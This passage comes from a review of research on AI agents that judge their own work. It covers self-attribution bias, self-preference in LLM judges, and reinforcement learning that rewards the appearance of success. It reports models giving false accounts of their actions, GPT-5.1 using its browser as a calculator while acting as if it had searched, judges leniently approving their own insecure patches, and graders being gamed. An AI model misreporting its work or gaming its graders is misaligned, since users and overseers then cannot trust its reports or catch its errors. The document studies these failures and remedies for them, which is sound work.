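Some researchers have begun to measure the second factor. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants judged whether an agent's output was correct, with or without a new interface for overseeing its work. The interface improved their judgements by only 0.18 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small, though it helped them find errors faster. It raised their confidence by 0.56 standard deviations, and by the most (0.85) when they judged a wrong output to be correct. A tool that helps people inspect an agent's work can therefore also make them more confident when they wrongly accept it.

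*HANSEL* (2026) describes a similar experiment with agents that search the web. Fourteen people checked agents' answers using two interfaces, one that presents evidence interactively and a standard one that shows the answer and links to its sources. The researchers measured how long people took and whether they verified the answers correctly. This design can show how often people accept a wrong answer, but 14 participants are too few for a precise estimate.

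People in both experiments were told to evaluate the agent's work, which may have made them more careful than a developer who wants to get on with the next task. But a developer can also run the software and knows what it is supposed to do. A more realistic study would give people work of their own to do with agents whose reports are sometimes false, and record what those people do with each report without asking them to judge it.

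## What goes wrong when an agent grades itself?

Checking an agent's report against the record takes time, so users may be tempted to ask the agent whether its work is right. Coding agents already review their own changes before a developer accepts them, and some assistants decide themselves whether an action is safe. If an agent grades its work too generously, a user who trusts the grade over-relies on the agent, just as if they had believed a false report.

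An agent can grade its own work generously for several reasons. It may be lenient towards work from earlier in the same conversation, or towards work labelled as its own. It may favour text that resembles what it would write, or lack the knowledge to see a mistake. Its training may also have rewarded work for looking successful. Researchers try to separate these causes by keeping the work the same and changing who judges it or how they present it to the judge.

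### Judging work in the conversation that produced it

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one experiment, models wrote patches (changes to a program's code) for real software bugs and rated each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. The software's own tests showed which patches worked.

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. For example, the same patch could appear in a user's message in a new conversation, in the model's own earlier turn, or in the same turn as the rating.

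Khullar and colleagues measured the damage with the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used earlier for people's confidence. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

| Where the patch appeared | GPT-5 rating its own patches | Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's patches |
|---|---|---|
| In a user's message, in a new conversation | 0.99 | – |
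| In the judge's earlier turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| In the same turn as the rating | 0.89 | 0.99 |

GPT-5 would have rated an incorrect patch of its own above a correct one about 1 time in 100 when it rated each patch in a new conversation. This would have happened about 8 times in 100 when the patch was in its own earlier turn, and 11 times in 100 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn.

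The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones. If every rating had risen by two points, the AUROC would have stayed the same, but more incorrect patches would have reached any fixed pass mark. A developer therefore has to look at the ratings as well as the AUROC.

Some shifts were extreme. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented it as the judge's own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in the opposite direction, where a judge was harsher on itself, were five to ten times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before rating did not consistently reduce the bias.

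Developers can easily miss this problem because they often test a judge on a fixed collection of work by people or other models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 when judging GPT-5's patches, even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. A developer who saw only that result would conclude that presenting work this way was harmless, and might set a pass mark that lets through many of the agent's own mistakes.

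GPT-5 wrote the patches in both columns of the table, and only the judge differs. GPT-5 might therefore be more affected by the format than Claude Sonnet 4 is, whoever wrote the patch. Khullar and colleagues provide better evidence that authorship matters, because they had models rate each other's patches as well as their own. Ratings were inflated mostly when the judge had written the patch, though they also shifted in some computer-use scenarios that the judges had not generated.

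The cause of this bias is unknown. A judge in the same conversation may be influenced by the argument for the answer that it has just read. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that models passed their own answers at similar rates whether they judged them directly or acted as separate judges that could see the reasoning. Both rates differed from those of judges that could not see it. Seeing the reasoning can't fully explain the results of Khullar and colleagues, who still found the bias after removing it. They also used short tasks, so the size of the effect in long working sessions is unknown.

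### Telling the judge who wrote the work

Khullar and colleagues tested whether telling a model that it wrote something makes it more lenient. They gave the judge insecure patches in a fresh context and told it that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. A model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten across these conditions, far less than when the patch appeared in the model's earlier turn.

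*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. In the study, ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

Chae and colleagues had each judge rate selections without labels, then paired its own selections with other models' selections that it had rated about equally. They then showed the judge each selection twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". All ten judges gave higher average ratings to selections labelled as their own. The average difference was 0.43 points, and it was about the same whether the label was true or false.

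The two results may be closer than they look. A difference of 0.43 is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, while half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues called their differences small because they compared them with the much larger effect of the conversation format. Chae and colleagues had 4,800 ratings and no such comparison, so even a modest effect was clear.

The task may matter too, because the label has more room to influence a rating when there is no right score, as with a list of story ingredients, than when the judge has something definite to find, such as a security flaw. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall scores by only 0.20 on a scale from 1 to 10 and lowered scores for feasibility. The studies also used different models, so testing both kinds of work with the same models would show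 which explanation is right.

In the published figures, most of the 0.43 difference came from harsher ratings of other models' work. The label "your own" raised scores by an average of 0.15 compared with ratings given without a label, and "another language model" lowered them by 0.28. Telling a judge that another model did the work may therefore make its ratings stricter, but not necessarily more accurate.

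### Familiar text or better text?

A judge might favour its own model's work because the text is familiar, even without a label or a shared conversation, which researchers call self-preference. Some earlier studies suggest that models give higher scores to text they can easily predict, which usually includes their own output. But a strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better.

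*Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from merit by subtracting an independent "gold" score from the score a judge gives its own answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) instead compare how different judges rank the same answers. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, and each model ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one.

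rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the judge that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +1. The table shows three of the eight judges. The two middle columns are calculated from the published percentages and biases.

| Judge | Competing answers ranked below its own | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank from the other judges | Rank bias |
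|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |
| Average of all eight | 65.2% | 3.4 | 4.7 | +1.22 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, but the percentage of competitors they ranked lower is a poor measure of bias because it can be high when a judge's answers are simply good. Claude Opus 5 nearly always preferred its own answer, but the other judges also ranked its answers highly. Its rank bias of 0.97 may understate its preference for its own answers, since the other judges already ranked them second on average and the bias could hardly have exceeded 1.

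Hiding who wrote each answer is not enough to prevent self-preference. In a test on 200 questions, the judges' average bias was 1.24 places when authorship was hidden and slightly lower, at 1.15, when it was shown. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference, with a bias of 1.26 places on 100 questions.

Rank bias shows that a model disagrees with other judges about its own work, but it doesn't show who is right. The other judges may share preferences that have little to do with medical quality. For example, answers twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues reported these results.

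Wording probably accounts for some of the preference. In the story experiment, the judges read sentences that none of them had written, and seven of the ten still gave their own selections higher average scores without labels. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the selections' quality and the judges' strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. The remaining difference was only 0.003 points.

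Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model had a recognisable pattern of choices that should have been familiar to it. But a model might favour familiar wording without favouring familiar choices, and the experiment can't rule that out because it removed differences in wording.

### Mistakes the judge shares with the agent

A model that lacks the knowledge to do a task may also be unable to recognise that it has failed. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 20 of 100 tasks. A judge that misses 10% of mistakes at random would miss about two. If the judge shares the misunderstanding that caused ten of the mistakes, it might miss all ten and one of the others, for a total of 11. It would make the same errors when grading anyone's work, so this isn't favouritism towards the agent.

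Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much apparent self-preference comes from this kind of error. They measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own answer on questions where it had answered worse than a competitor. They then replaced the judge's answer with a similarly poor one from another model. If the judge was just as likely to vote for the replacement, it had misjudged the question but hadn't favoured itself.

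On multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%. Subtracting the probability it gave to other models' wrong answers left only 0.3 percentage points. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the same subtraction left 23.3 of 65.4 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, judges' general difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

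The 89.6% may not apply to newer judges, because these models were older and the larger ones tended to show more bias that judging errors could not explain. The result also varied by task, with nearly all of the apparent self-preference disappearing on mathematics problems, compared with about two-thirds on questions that test truthfulness.

Judging errors could also explain part of the result for Qwen 3.8 27B in Ansari and colleagues' study. Qwen's own answers were among the worst, and a judge that ranks partly at random moves every answer towards the middle, which raises the worst ones. Such errors can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which moved its own answers from near the middle almost to the top.

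In the patch experiment, GPT-5 could usually distinguish its failed patches from its successful ones when it judged them in a new conversation (AUROC 0.99). Its poorer judgement in the original conversation therefore can't be due only to an inability to recognise failures.

### Training that rewards the appearance of success

Developers train many agents with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the agent's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A grader that can't tell finished work from work that looks finished will sometimes reward a false claim. Suppose the grader gives 1 point to an attempt it judges successful and 0 to any other, and it misses 30% of false claims. An agent that can't do the task averages 0.3 points by claiming success and 0 by admitting failure. To remove this incentive, the developer would have to give more than 0.3 points for an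 admission or penalise the false claims that the grader catches.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) suggests that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. The card documents o3's false claims about its actions, mentioned earlier, and offers this reward as a possible cause, but it has no experiment that isolates the reward's effect.

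A later case links reward to behaviour more directly. Jayjader, a forum user, quotes an OpenAI passage about a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. GPT-5.1 learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, and this made up most of its deceptive behaviour at release. The quotation is second-hand, but OpenAI confirms in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that it had found a behaviour called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

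Both cases concern misleading reports and behaviour, not self-grading. A model that has learned to make its work look successful might also grade that work highly, but this is conjecture. If training had made GPT-5 overrate its patches in every context, it would probably not have judged them so accurately in a new conversation. Training might instead have taught models to defend what they have already said in a conversation. Khullar and colleagues did not test this, and say the cause of the bias still needs investigation.

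### Starting a fresh review

The simplest remedy is to copy the finished work into a new conversation and ask for a review there. Khullar and colleagues' results support this for patches. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested it on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five deliberately added errors, and the same model reviewed them under four conditions. The F1 score combines the two percentages to its left in the table.

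| Review | What the reviewer saw | Errors found | Findings that were real errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | Finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| New session with instructions | Finished work and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, one review | Full history | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | Full history and first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

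Review in a new session did clearly better than a second review in the same session, but not clearly better than a single review. Song originally reported a clear advantage over all three alternatives. Song's corrected version excludes one set of results whose origin could not be verified, and the advantage over two of the alternatives is no longer statistically significant. The remaining records also lack the models' original output, so this is weak evidence.

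The experiment may also understate the value of a fresh review, because the errors were planted in the model's work rather than made by the model. Song cites a study by Tsui in which 14 models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from outside. Testing a judge on other models' patches hides part of the bias for the same reason. Even in the best condition, the model found only about 28% of the errors, so a fresh review would still leave most of them for the user to find.

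### Using a different judge

A different model may notice mistakes that the agent and a fresh copy of it would both miss. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several model families, because models from one developer may share preferences and gaps in knowledge.

Their figures suggest that having another model from the same family grade the answers helps little. Judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer. If the 1.27-place and 1.22-place biases are both simple averages over the same rankings, models ranked their own answers about 1.39 places higher than judges from other families did, and the other model in the family ranked those answers about 1.16 places higher.

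A judge from a different model family may still not be independent of the agent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured models that behaved similarly to themselves. A different judge can also be less capable than the agent, and may then give random grades instead of biased ones.

### Checking the record instead

A judge needs to be independent of the agent, but it also needs a record of what the agent did, so that it can check a report instead of deciding whether it sounds right. The detector described earlier, which looks for unfaithful reports, did better when it compared each claim with the record. OverclaimBench could count unread files only because it had the agents' tool results.

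A separate judge can still be misled by a convincing argument if it reads the agent's reasoning along with the results, as happened in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. A developer could guard against this by giving the judge the user's request, the tool results and the final state of the work, but not the agent's explanation of why it succeeded. For code, running the tests is better still. The patch experiment used tests to determine whether the models' ratings were right.

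### Training models to admit failure

Developers can also try to change what the agent reports. OpenAI rewarded its GPT-5 reasoning model for admitting failure on impossible tasks, including coding jobs without the necessary network access, searches with broken tools and questions about missing images. The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive in later tests.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
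|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These are large improvements, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the figures don't show how much the new rewards contributed. The tests also closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a public test of whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, the score rose only from 0.44 to 0.53. GPT-5.1's calculator habit shows that a later model can develop a kind of deception that earlier training did not cover.

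OpenAI has also worked on training models to confess, or report honestly on their own conduct. Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias when monitoring implicitly presents the work as the model's own, and they give confessions as an example of such monitoring. A fair test of confessions would therefore use failures the model produced itself and compare each confession with the execution record.

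Training an agent to admit its failures requires identifying them. If a task is impossible, the developer knows in advance that a claim of success is false and can reward an admission of failure, but on ordinary work the developer first has to find out whether the agent succeeded. A grader that misses a failure can't reward the agent for admitting it, and may instead reward a false claim of success.
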